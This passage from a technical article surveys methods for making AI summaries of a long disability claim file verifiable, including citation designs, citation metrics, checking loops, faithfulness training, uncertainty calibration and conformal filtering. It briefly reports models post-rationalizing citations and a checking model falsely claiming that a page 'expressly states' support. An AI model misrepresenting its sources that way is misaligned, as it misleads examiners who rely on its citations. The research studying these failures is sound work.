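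The prompt includes its purpose because Anthropic advises explaining the reason for an instruction, and it ends with the main prohibition, as Google recommends. The topics are specific to this claim, so an examiner would need to change them for another. The summary could still omit evidence on an unlisted topic, such as a second injury.

A prompt cannot recover information the model never received, such as a lifting limit that the scanning software misread without marking it as doubtful. The model may also overlook "I tried going back for a bit" in the interview, both when it collects passages and when it checks the draft. Asking for page numbers does not ensure that they are correct, because the model generates them like any other text.

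## Linking each statement to its source

A system can label every passage of the source and have ordinary software track the labels, rather than relying on a model to write the right page number. Designs differ mainly in whether the system picks the passages before, while, or after the model writes.

### Three ways to attach citations

In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), the model selects passages, plans which ones each sentence will draw on, and then writes one sentence at a time from those passages. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, developed a version for groups of news articles. The system takes in the articles and works in five steps:

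1. The model splits each article into single claims and copies out the words that support each claim.
2. Software searches the article for the copied words and stores their position. It drops any claim whose words it cannot find.
3. The system merges claims that state the same fact, keeping all their positions, and links claims that contradict each other.
4. It selects the most important claims. The model writes the summary from them and ends each sentence with the labels of the claims it used.
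5. A checking model compares each sentence with the cited words, and the system repairs or drops sentences that fail.

Every sentence in the summary is linked to specific words in the source, but Guan points out that those words may not support it. The model may misread a passage in the first step, or add the wrong name or date when it rewrites a claim to stand alone. The software may find the right words in the wrong place, the system may merge two claims that differ slightly, and the final check may be wrong. As with prompts that ask for quotations first, a passage the system does not select cannot reach the summary.

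Another weakness is that models copy inexactly. Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025), in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, asked models to quote evidence for summaries of long texts such as stories, legal documents and research papers. Only 11% of GPT-4o mini's quotations matched the source exactly, although 96% shared at least half of their text with it. Software therefore has to accept near matches, as Guan's does, but a near match can omit a hedge, as when a model copies "possible fracture of a vertebra" as "fracture of a vertebra". To preserve the hedge, the system should use the matching words from the source instead of the model's copy.

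Adding citations afterward is simpler. The system takes a finished summary and its source, searches for the passage that best supports each sentence, and returns the same text with citations. This works with any summary, even one a person wrote. However, the system may cite a passage that merely resembles the sentence, and when a sentence combines facts from several pages, it may find only one of those pages. If nothing fits, the sentence has no citation, which can be a useful warning to an examiner.

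In the remaining design, the model writes the text and citations together. In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this with documents of up to 100,000 tokens. Software first gives each source sentence an eight-character tag. The model then reads the tagged document and writes a summary with a tag after each claim. Software can confirm that a tag exists, but not that the tagged sentence supports the claim.

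### Citation precision and citation recall

*Cite Pretrain* (2025) gives the usual definitions. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Here is a five-sentence summary of the claim file, assuming that the claimant talks about sitting on page 146 of the interview and about work on page 158:

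| Sentence | Pages cited | Pages that support it | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fell from a loading dock on March 3. | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A radiologist reported a possible vertebral fracture and advised an MRI. | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| She said that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes and that she worked for two weeks in April. | 146, 158 | 146, 158 | Yes |
| She takes gabapentin. | 61, 88 | 61 | Yes |
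| Tests confirmed that she cannot lift more than 10 pounds. | 203 | None | No |

Five of the seven citations support their sentence, so precision is 5/7, or 71%. Four of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 4/5, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 75% here.

Rules for scoring citations vary. *MMLongCite* (2025) counts a citation as correct only if removing it would leave the statement unsupported. A sentence that cites two copies of the same radiology report therefore gets no credit for either, because each makes the other unnecessary. This makes the rule a poor fit for a disability file in which half of the material repeats.

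Neither measure detects omissions. Deleting the last sentence would raise precision to 83% and recall to 100%, yet the summary would still not mention the doctor's lifting limit or the missing Appendix C. The first sentence also gets full marks, although page 61 gives a different date. *TracSum* (2025), a test of medical summaries, also measures how many facts from a reference summary appear in the system's summary. This can reveal omissions, but someone has to write the reference summary first.

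### How the designs compare

Guan tested the designs on news and used a separate model to judge the citations:

| Design | Citation precision |
|---|---|
| Claims selected first (Guan's system) | 84% |
| The same system with citations added afterward | 79% |
| Passages selected first (*Attribute First, then Generate*) | 76% |
| Text and citations together, from a prompt | 59% |

The first two rows differ only in when the system assigns citations, so timing accounts for just five points. But when the system added citations afterward, 11% of sentences had none, and the average number of passages cited per claim fell from 1.8 to 1.3.

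People who checked the summaries judged 89% of the claims from Guan's system fully supported and took 9 seconds to check each claim. The figures were 82% and 14 seconds for *Attribute First, then Generate*, and 68% and 31 seconds for the prompted model. Most of the time saved came from citing a few words instead of a whole passage. Guan's system costs about eight times as much as a single request, which is easier to justify for a benefits decision than for a quick overview of the news.

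For high-stakes work, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend adding citations after the text is written. In their tests, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B, this usually found more of the correct sources than citing while writing. On questions about long documents, it found 78% of them, compared with 65%. However, both approaches scored only 12% on a measure that also penalizes wrong citations, so these results are weak support for either one.

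### Citing sentences or paragraphs

Citing short passages saves the reader time but can make a model cite less accurately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four open models 585 tasks based on long documents, including government reports. They divided the documents into units of 1 to 32 sentences and compared statements that cited similar amounts of text.

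Citation quality was lowest with units of one or two sentences and usually highest with four to eight. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for a statement, its F1 score was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with eight-sentence units. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since a long unit counts toward precision if any of it is relevant. Unit size had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

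The meaning of a sentence often depends on the sentences around it. Suppose the doctor wrote, "She should not lift more than 10 pounds. This applies until I see her in six weeks." If a summary includes the time limit but cites only the first sentence, the citation doesn't fully support it. The model could instead cite the whole paragraph, and software could highlight the sentences that best match the summary. This might still save the reader much of the time that citing single sentences would.

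Wright and colleagues found that models often neglected evidence in the middle of long inputs. Training on about 2,000 artificial documents led models to draw evidence from more varied parts of the input, and for Llama 3.1 8B it raised the share of exact quotations from 44% to 78%.

### Citations that did not shape the text

A model can also write a sentence first and then cite a passage that looks suitable. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. For example, a model may state from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that happens to agree or one that only mentions Berlin.

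Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether planted words could change which passage a model cites. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, answered questions from five short passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

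The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but for only 2.9% on questions based on web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better overall. The test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement is possible.

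These were short question-answering tasks, so the rates may not apply to summaries of long files. The problem still matters for the claim file, where many pages share the same wording. A model could cite a therapist's page for the doctor's lifting limit because both mention "10 pounds". If the cited page supports the statement, an examiner can verify it there whether or not the model used that page. But she can't conclude from a correct citation that the model considered the evidence before writing the sentence.

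### A system for heart-failure records

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) built a system that selects information from a patient's record before writing the summary, a method they call "extract-then-abstract". They used doctors' knowledge of heart failure to choose a "bundle" of items to look for in each record and cover in every summary, such as past heart procedures, diuretic doses and ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat).

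The system takes the patient's most recent notes of several kinds, including the last discharge summary and outpatient visit. GPT-4o looks for each item in each note, and software groups the results with the note's type and date. GPT-4o then writes a summary from these results, with instructions to point out inconsistencies. The summary ends with a list of its source notes. The references were not clickable, and some physicians disliked scrolling to the bottom to find them.

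In the pilot, eight physicians reviewed the same eight patients and answered 19 questions about each. They alternated between using the record alone and using it with the summary.

| | Record alone | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. With so few physicians and patients, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Physicians who relied more on the summary finished faster, but they chose when to rely on it and may have done so when it was most complete. All eight physicians said they were likely to use such summaries in practice.

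The physicians used the summary alone for 82.7% of the questions about heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm something in a summary than to trust that something missing from the summary is also missing from the record. The physicians were right to be careful, because the system did not process older notes, emergency department notes or records from other institutions. Links to source notes cannot help a reader find information in notes that the system did not process.

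### Checking loops

A system can also check a finished draft and correct what fails. Most such loops follow this procedure:

1. Split the draft into claims.
2. Search the source for evidence on each claim.
3. Have a model estimate whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Keep claims above a set threshold, and delete or correct the rest.
5. Check the corrected text again, and stop when every claim passes or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds.

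Splitting a text into statements can remove a hedge, and the later steps then check the wrong statement. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore keeps negations, quantities, time limits and hedges when it splits a text.

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model answers yes or no to whether the source supports a claim. The claim's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The score is not calibrated, and the threshold for passing is 0.50. The paper compares three ways to handle a failed claim: deleting it, replacing it with the closest text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. If the rewrite fails the check, the system tries the closest source text, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim.

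If "She fractured a vertebra" fails the check in the claim file, deleting it removes all mention of the injury, while replacing it with the radiologist's sentence restores the word "possible". The method in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) changes only the claims that fail, and as little of their wording as it can. It checks at most ten claims, which is enough for most news summaries but could leave much of a longer summary unchecked.

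*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking unsupported statements in the displayed summary. An examiner would then see that the lifting tests need attention, whereas deleting the statements would hide the problem. The study did not test how readers respond to the marks.

Guan's results suggest that checking works best when the system can repair a sentence instead of dropping it. In Guan's own system, the final check raised citation precision from 77% to 84% and barely changed recall. That system stored each claim's position in the source, so the check could usually correct a citation and keep the sentence. When Guan applied the same check to the model that wrote the summary and its citations together, precision rose only from 59% to 64%, and the summaries lost much of their content.

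These loops mainly miss omissions. They start from the draft, so they don't check for the two weeks of work in April if the draft never mentions them. Each deletion can add another omission. *LongSumEval* (2026) uses questions and answers as feedback for revising summaries of long documents. Questions could help find omissions if someone writes them from the source or from a list of what the reader needs, but questions drawn only from the draft would miss the same content.

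The evidence search can also miss a page that conflicts with the claim, such as the one with the other date of the fall. Some loops also use evidence from outside the file, such as the two methods in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025), which can use a search engine or the model's own knowledge. Outside evidence could correct a false statement about the world, but it could also add the purpose of gabapentin to a summary of a file that never gives it.

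Finally, the checking model can invent support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) replaced correct page references in legal citations with wrong ones. GPT-5 accepted a page about competition between casinos as the source of a quotation about reading statements in context, and justified this with a similar sentence that was not on the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong citations it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not.

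### Training a model to be more faithful

Correction takes extra time for every summary, so researchers have also tried to train models to make fewer errors. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, used 111,897 summaries that four small models had written of news articles and short dialogues. GPT-4o marked the words in each summary that did not agree with the source. Summaries without marks served as good examples. In the others, training discouraged only the marked words, since most of the text was usually fine.

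The researchers tried three methods. Two of them change the training loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to a marked word, and ε is the weight of the bad examples, the penalties are:

- gradient ascent: ε log p
- unlikelihood training: −ε log(1 − p)

Both penalties fall as the marked word becomes less likely. The gradient ascent penalty has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing its loss by pushing the word's probability toward zero. The unlikelihood penalty cannot fall below zero. This may explain why unlikelihood training remained stable, while gradient ascent worked only with a very small weight and otherwise made the model write less coherently. The third method trains one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones, then adds the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

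For Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues, training on good summaries alone gave a faithfulness score of 4.58 out of 5. Gradient ascent raised it to 4.64, unlikelihood training to 4.75 and the third method to 4.76. GPT-4o marked the training data and gave these scores, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. A separate automatic measure also improved, so those preferences are less likely to explain the whole gain. But the texts were short, and the study does not show that the benefit extends to a 300-page file.

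Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, created the bad examples deliberately. They took good summaries, replaced names and other details with false ones, and added unsupported material to some sentences. The model then learned from pairs of good and corrupted summaries through direct preference optimization. This method makes the good version more likely relative to the bad one, compared with the model before training. GPT-4o measured the share of supported statements:

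| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Trained on good summaries | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The pairs helped the two smallest models but gave no advantage over ordinary training at 3 or 7 billion parameters. Heavier corruption worked less well, perhaps because the model learned to recognize a difference in style. Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tend to score higher on faithfulness, so they also measured completeness. The average of the two scores rose only from 0.62 to 0.65 for the smallest model.

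A checking loop can also supply training examples. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), a detector marks unsupported statements, a model revises them, and the results help train a model to write faithful summaries.

Training a model to cite does not necessarily make it more faithful. A model judge detected no unsupported facts in 90.5% of sui-1's summaries, the same share as for the model Droste and colleagues started from, though the training improved format and coverage. TrueBrief's corrupted summaries contain false names and added material, which do not directly teach a model to keep hedges. To teach that, the summaries would need to include errors such as replacing "possible fracture" with "fracture".

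### When a correct citation misleads

Suppose the claimant says on page 158 that she went back to work in April, and on page 159 that the pain stopped her after two weeks. The summary sentence "She went back to work in April (page 158)" is accurate and correctly cited. It would get full marks for precision and recall, but it could lead an examiner to think that she had recovered. An examiner who follows the link will see that page 158 supports the sentence and may not read page 159.

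A checker limited to "supported" or "not supported" will accept that sentence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives model judges another option for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the reader's impression. The judges used it too rarely, even though their instructions allowed it. *SemanticCite* (2025) similarly calls for a revision when a citation states the main finding correctly but omits its limits, for example by turning a benefit that "some studies" found into a guarantee. A judge can apply either rule only if its input includes the qualifying text.

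The system therefore has to search for passages that limit or contradict a statement as well as those that support it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* first checks a claim against each chunk and then against the whole source, which gives the checker a chance to find page 159. Guan's system looks for contradictions before it writes. On 245 news stories, its summaries gave both sides of 61% of the conflicts between sources, compared with 22% for *Attribute First, then Generate* and 18% for the prompted model. A search for contradictions could still miss page 159, because the pain that ended her work does not contradict her return to it.

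## How a system estimates and states its own doubt

A check usually labels a statement "supported" or "not supported", although the evidence is often less clear. For example, the smudged figure on page 61 of the claim file is probably 10 but might be 40. A system that reports a limit of 10 pounds therefore needs to estimate how likely that reading is to be right and show the estimate to the examiner.

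### What the probability refers to

"80% confident" means little unless the reader knows what the 80% refers to. For a claim in a summary, it should be the probability that the source supports the claim. Researchers have mostly studied the probability that an answer is true, because they test their methods on general-knowledge questions. These probabilities can differ when, for example, a model correctly says that gabapentin treats nerve pain but nothing in the source supports the claim.

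A system should leave doubt expressed in the source out of its own confidence estimate. The summary sentence "A radiologist reported a possible fracture" may deserve a confidence of 99% because page 88 of the source contains exactly that report, even if the chance of a fracture is only 50%. If the system lowered its confidence because of the word "possible", it would count the radiologist's doubt as its own.

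### Token probabilities

A model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one, so the simplest signal of doubt is a low probability for the token it picked. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use a common formula to combine the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of a text with n tokens:

exp[(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n]

Suppose the sentence about the lifting limit has ten tokens, and the model gave nine of them a probability of 0.98 and the token "10" a probability of 0.4. The combined score is 0.90, which nearly hides the one doubtful token, so here too the system needs separate scores for numbers, dates and names. A low probability can also be harmless. In a sentence about the MRI, the model divides probability between "advised" and "recommended", although the meaning is the same with either word.

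Partalidou, Passali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Summarization of Cardiovascular Articles*, tested this signal on actual summaries. Five small medical models summarized 205 articles on heart disease, and two automatic checkers compared the summaries with the articles' abstracts. For two of the models, certainty and checker scores rose together almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.0 in absolute value. But the published significance values match what four data points would give, so the correlations probably compare a few averages and are weak evidence about individual claims.

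Token entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over the next token, also depends on how the model picks words. When Qwen 7B chose only among its most likely words, its average token entropy fell from 0.99 to 0.16, but one checker's score for the summaries hardly changed, from 0.23 to 0.24.

### Agreement across repeated summaries

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that commercial systems often hide token probabilities. A system can instead summarize the file several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and check which claims recur. This takes a lot of computation, because 20 summaries of the claim file require reading 3.1 million tokens.

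It is also unclear how to count a summary that does not mention the claim. Suppose the two weeks of work in April appear in six of 20 summaries, and the other 14 leave them out for lack of space. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses a model judge to decide whether each repeated response supports a statement, and counts support as 1, no support as 0 and unclear cases as 0.5. The claim about April would score 30% if the judge treated silence as no support, and 65% if it treated silence as unclear. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) counts only contradictions, so the same claim would score 100%. This rule does not penalize details that summaries often leave out, but it would also give 100% to an invention that appears in one summary and that no other summary contradicts.

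These researchers worked mainly with questions, where every response addresses the same point. A summarizing system can also get responses that address one point by turning each claim into a question, such as "Did she work after the accident?", and answering it repeatedly from the file.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a system's repeated answers to a question vary in meaning, rather than in wording. The system puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, then calculates the entropy across the groups. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver when asked for the capital of Canada. "Toronto" and "The answer is Toronto" belong to one group, but the different cities produce high entropy, which is a sign of a possible hallucination.

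Suppose the system answers the question "What lifting limit did the doctor set?" ten times. Seven answers mean 10 pounds, two mean 40 pounds and one means that there is no limit. With the formula in *HalluScan* (2026), where pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Entropy is measured here in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, so it needs access to token probabilities.

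Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, not how many support any one of them. If five answers meant 10 pounds and five meant 40, the entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.69, even though only five answers would support 10 pounds, instead of seven. The system should therefore also consider that seven of the ten answers agreed on "10 pounds" when deciding whether to print it.

Semantic entropy works poorly on whole summaries. Two summaries entail each other only if they contain the same information, so ten accurate summaries with slightly different details could form ten groups and get the maximum score. This is another reason to test one claim at a time.

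### Errors that every summary repeats

Agreement shows whether the model would give the same answer again, not whether the answer matches the file. If the text recognition program turned the smudge into "40", all ten answers will give 40 pounds and the entropy will be zero. If the model overlooks page 4 every time, every answer will date the fall to March 13. A model that tends to shorten "possible fracture" to "fracture" may also do so in all ten summaries, and their agreement will make the unhedged claim look reliable.

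High disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a claim, but agreement is only weak evidence that the claim is correct. Repetition is more informative if it changes whatever might have caused the error. The system can use a different model, put the pages in a different order, or read page 61 with a second recognition program, although both programs may misread the same smudge.

### Checker scores and stated confidence

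A separate checker that compares a claim with the source text can catch "fracture" where the radiologist wrote "possible fracture", however often the summarizer repeats the error. Its score estimates whether the text supports the claim, which is the right thing to measure. But if a digit was misread from a scanned page, the checker will miss the error unless it reads the scan itself.

Another option is to have a language model state its confidence in each claim. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with scoring by small entailment models, on tasks that included writing short biographies from a person's Wikipedia page, which is close to summarizing. The entailment models did at least as well, and by the paper's figures one pass took about a thirtieth of the computing.

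Larger language models were not reliably better raters. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did as well as the one with 32 billion. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no answers, and averaging several ratings helped. Having the model reason first or highlight the evidence did not reliably help.

### Measuring calibration

Whatever the signal, someone has to compare it with how often the source really supports the claims. Two common measures do this. Expected calibration error sorts claims into groups by stated confidence. It takes the gap between average confidence and the share of supported claims in each group, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the notation of Tao and colleagues, where group Bₘ contains |Bₘ| of the n claims:

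ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The Brier score skips the groups. It takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for supported, 0 for unsupported), squares it, and averages the result over all claims:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a system gives these confidences to 20 claims:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Supported | Calibration gap | Sum of squared errors |
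|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.90 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 0.20 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, and the Brier score is 3.40 / 20 = 0.17. If another system writes "60%" beside every claim, its calibration error is 0 because the source supports 12 of the 20, but an examiner could not tell which claims to check. Its Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than the first system's 0.17. Because a useless system can have a calibration error of 0, researchers often also report the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

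Tao and colleagues report both for GPT-5 mini on 1,000 general-knowledge questions:

| Signal | Calibration error | Chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges in the answer, without special instructions | 0.29 | 57% |
| Hedges, with an instruction to hedge when unsure | 0.23 | 67% |
| A stated percentage | 0.33 | 79% |
| Agreement in meaning across repeated answers | 0.11 | 81% |

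The stated percentages had the worst calibration but separated correct answers from incorrect ones almost as well as repeated answers did. Software can often correct poor calibration. If the source supports only 70% of the claims marked "90%", the software can display 70% instead. This correction doesn't help when a signal ranks claims at random.

A system can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for one kind of claim. For example, it may be correct on 90% of the claims it marks "90%", but on only about 70% of those that depend on handwriting. Developers should therefore measure calibration separately for dates, doses and readings from poor scans.

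### Rankings that depend on the quality metric

Measuring uncertainty in summaries also requires deciding what counts as a bad summary. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark presented at the EMNLP conference, showed that the results depend heavily on that decision. It tested 14 uncertainty methods against 31 measures of quality. The summaries came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and an older model called BART, and covered emails, BBC articles and dialogues.

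A method scored well if it ranked summaries in the same order as the quality measure. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. These are the results for three of the methods on Llama 2's email summaries:

| Quality measure | Probability of the whole summary | Distance from familiar examples | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap with a human summary) | 0.21 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
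| SummaC (consistency with the source) | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| UniEval (consistency with the source) | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.38 |

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when it judges its own output. It ranked last by ROUGE-L and first by SummaC among the six methods that He and colleagues compared in this test. A summary can use different words from the human-written one and still be accurate, so those two measures can reasonably disagree. But P(True) also ranked last by UniEval, which, like SummaC, is supposed to measure consistency with the source.

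Even the best of the six methods averaged only 0.12 across the 31 measures. In the dialogue test, where people had rated the summaries, the methods also struggled to beat chance. He and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the models are old, so newer systems may do better. Still, an uncertainty method said to work on summaries may only predict low word overlap. Developers should test any method used for the claim file against human judgments of whether the pages support each claim.

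### Filtering claims with a guarantee

A confidence score does not by itself determine which claims are safe to print. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to choose a threshold with a known error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to claims in a model's output. With 99 past files for calibration and an allowed error rate of 10%, the procedure would be:

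1. The system summarizes each of the 99 files, splits the summaries into claims and gives each claim a support score from 0 to 1.
2. Reviewers compare every claim with its file and mark it as supported or unsupported.
3. For each summary, software records the highest score of any unsupported claim, or 0 if there is none. A threshold at that level would have removed all the unsupported claims.
4. Software sorts the 99 recorded scores. Since (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, the 90th smallest becomes the threshold.
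5. In each new summary, the system drops every claim that scores below the threshold and joins the remaining claims into a text. It should also drop claims that score exactly at the threshold, as Chen and colleagues do.

If the threshold is 0.82, "She takes gabapentin", which scores 0.97, stays in the summary, and "Tests confirmed her limits", which scores 0.41, is left out.

The guarantee follows from where the new file's score would rank among the old scores. Applying step 3 to the new file would give it a score too. If the new file resembles the old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score, in which case the filter removes every unsupported claim.

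In the long run, at least 90% of filtered summaries will contain no unsupported claims. This is a stricter guarantee than having 90% of claims supported. It is an average over many files, so it does not give the probability for any particular one. Nine example files are enough for a 10% error rate, and 99 are enough for 1%, although a small set can produce a very strict threshold.

The guarantee depends on the new files resembling the old ones and on correct labels in step 2. If an agency calibrates the filter on typed records and then uses it on handwritten ones, the guarantee no longer holds. Changing the summarizing model can break it too. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims from GPT-4 and used it on claims from other models, and the share of fully correct outputs sometimes fell below the target. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible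 false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration data restored the target rate, but the filter then left many more outputs empty.

Empty outputs are a general problem because an output with no claims contains no unsupported claims and so counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the effect of filtering on answers generated from retrieved passages, using two models, three datasets and a target of 95%. Filtering raised the share of fully supported answers from 56% to 76% before filtering to 96% to 97% after it, but only 4% to 31% of the claims survived, and 49% to 90% of the answers were empty. Part of the reason is that they calibrated on only 30 questions at a time. At a 95% target, the formula then selects the highest of the 30 scores, so a single confident error determines the threshold.

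Mohri and Hashimoto had more encouraging results with GPT-4, where filtering raised the share of entirely correct biographies from 30% to 80% and kept most of the claims. GPT-4 wrote these biographies from memory, so the test does not show how many claims filtering would keep in a summary of a supplied document.

The guarantee does not cover omissions, and filtering can create new ones. If the claim about the lifting limit scores 0.78 because of the smudge, the filter removes it, and the examiner will not learn from the summary that the doctor set a limit. The filter might also keep the claim that she returned to work in April but remove the claim that pain made her stop.

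### Keeping the important sentences

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to limit omissions. The system scores each sentence of the source for importance and keeps those above a threshold. To set the threshold, people, or in some datasets software, first mark the important sentences in a set of calibration documents. For each document, the system records the lowest score among its important sentences, since a higher threshold would lose that sentence. With 99 documents and a 10% error rate, the 10th smallest of these scores becomes the threshold. At least 90% of new summaries will then contain every important sentence, again on average and only if the new documents resemble the calibration documents.

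Users can relax the requirement, for example by accepting summaries that keep 80% of the important sentences. They can also supply their own labels, so an examiner and a surgeon would get different thresholds.

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on earnings calls, customer service chats, news, scientific papers and doctor-patient conversations. The guarantee held, but the summaries were long. When required to keep 80% of the important sentences in 80% of documents, the best scoring model removed only 37% of the sentences from earnings calls, although just 10% were important. At that rate, the claim file would shrink from 300 pages to about 190.

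The guarantee covers sentences copied word for word, so it no longer holds if a model rewrites them to make the text shorter and smoother. In the test on earnings calls, selecting sentences and then rewriting them still retained much more of the important information than asking GPT-4o mini directly for a summary that kept a given share of it. The direct summaries kept that share only 55% to 70% of the time, against a target of 80%. For the claim file, the method may be most useful as an intermediate step that chooses which passages a summarizer must account for.

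### Internal confidence and accuracy

Instead of filtering out doubtful claims, a system can keep them and state its doubt in words. Those words can match either the model's internal confidence or its accuracy. Suppose 19 of 20 repeated answers give the lifting limit as 10 pounds, so the model's internal confidence, measured by agreement, is 95%. If past checks show that such readings of smudged digits are right only 70% of the time, "almost certainly" matches the internal confidence and "probably" matches the accuracy. An examiner needs the word that matches accuracy, because she wants to know whether the file supports the claim. Much of the research tries to match wording to internal confidence instead, and often calls such wording "faithful", which doesn't mean faithful to a source.

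Eikema and colleagues developed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model to use hedges that match its internal confidence. They had a model answer each question ten times and estimated its confidence in each answer from how often the other answers contradicted it. They then added a hedge to each answer, using a fixed table based on how people interpret such words. Confidence between 40% and 55% became "possible", 55% to 70% became "likely", and anything over 90% became "certain". They trained the model on these hedged answers so it could hedge without repeated sampling.

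The match between the model's words and its internal confidence was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relation. For OLMo 2 13B, the score on general-knowledge questions rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while an instruction to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions.

Some of the resulting sentences would confuse readers of a summary. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". Elsley was the model's best guess, given with low confidence, but a reader would take the sentence as a denial. In the claim file, "It is unlikely that the limit is 40 pounds" would sound like evidence for some other limit.

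MetaFaith has the same goal but requires no training. A language model writes instructions telling another model to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer, and the developer adds them to that model's prompt. In tests on 14 models and ten datasets of questions, mathematics and similar tasks, Liu, Yona and colleagues found that this improved the match between stated and internal confidence by up to 61%. People preferred the results to those of a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time. The researchers also found that methods designed to match stated confidence to accuracy could worsen its match with internal confidence, so a developer may have to choose between the two.

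Retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration, the method of Yeh and colleagues, aims at accuracy. It begins with an estimate μ of how confident an answer is and corrects it using answers that people or software have already marked right or wrong:

μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b)

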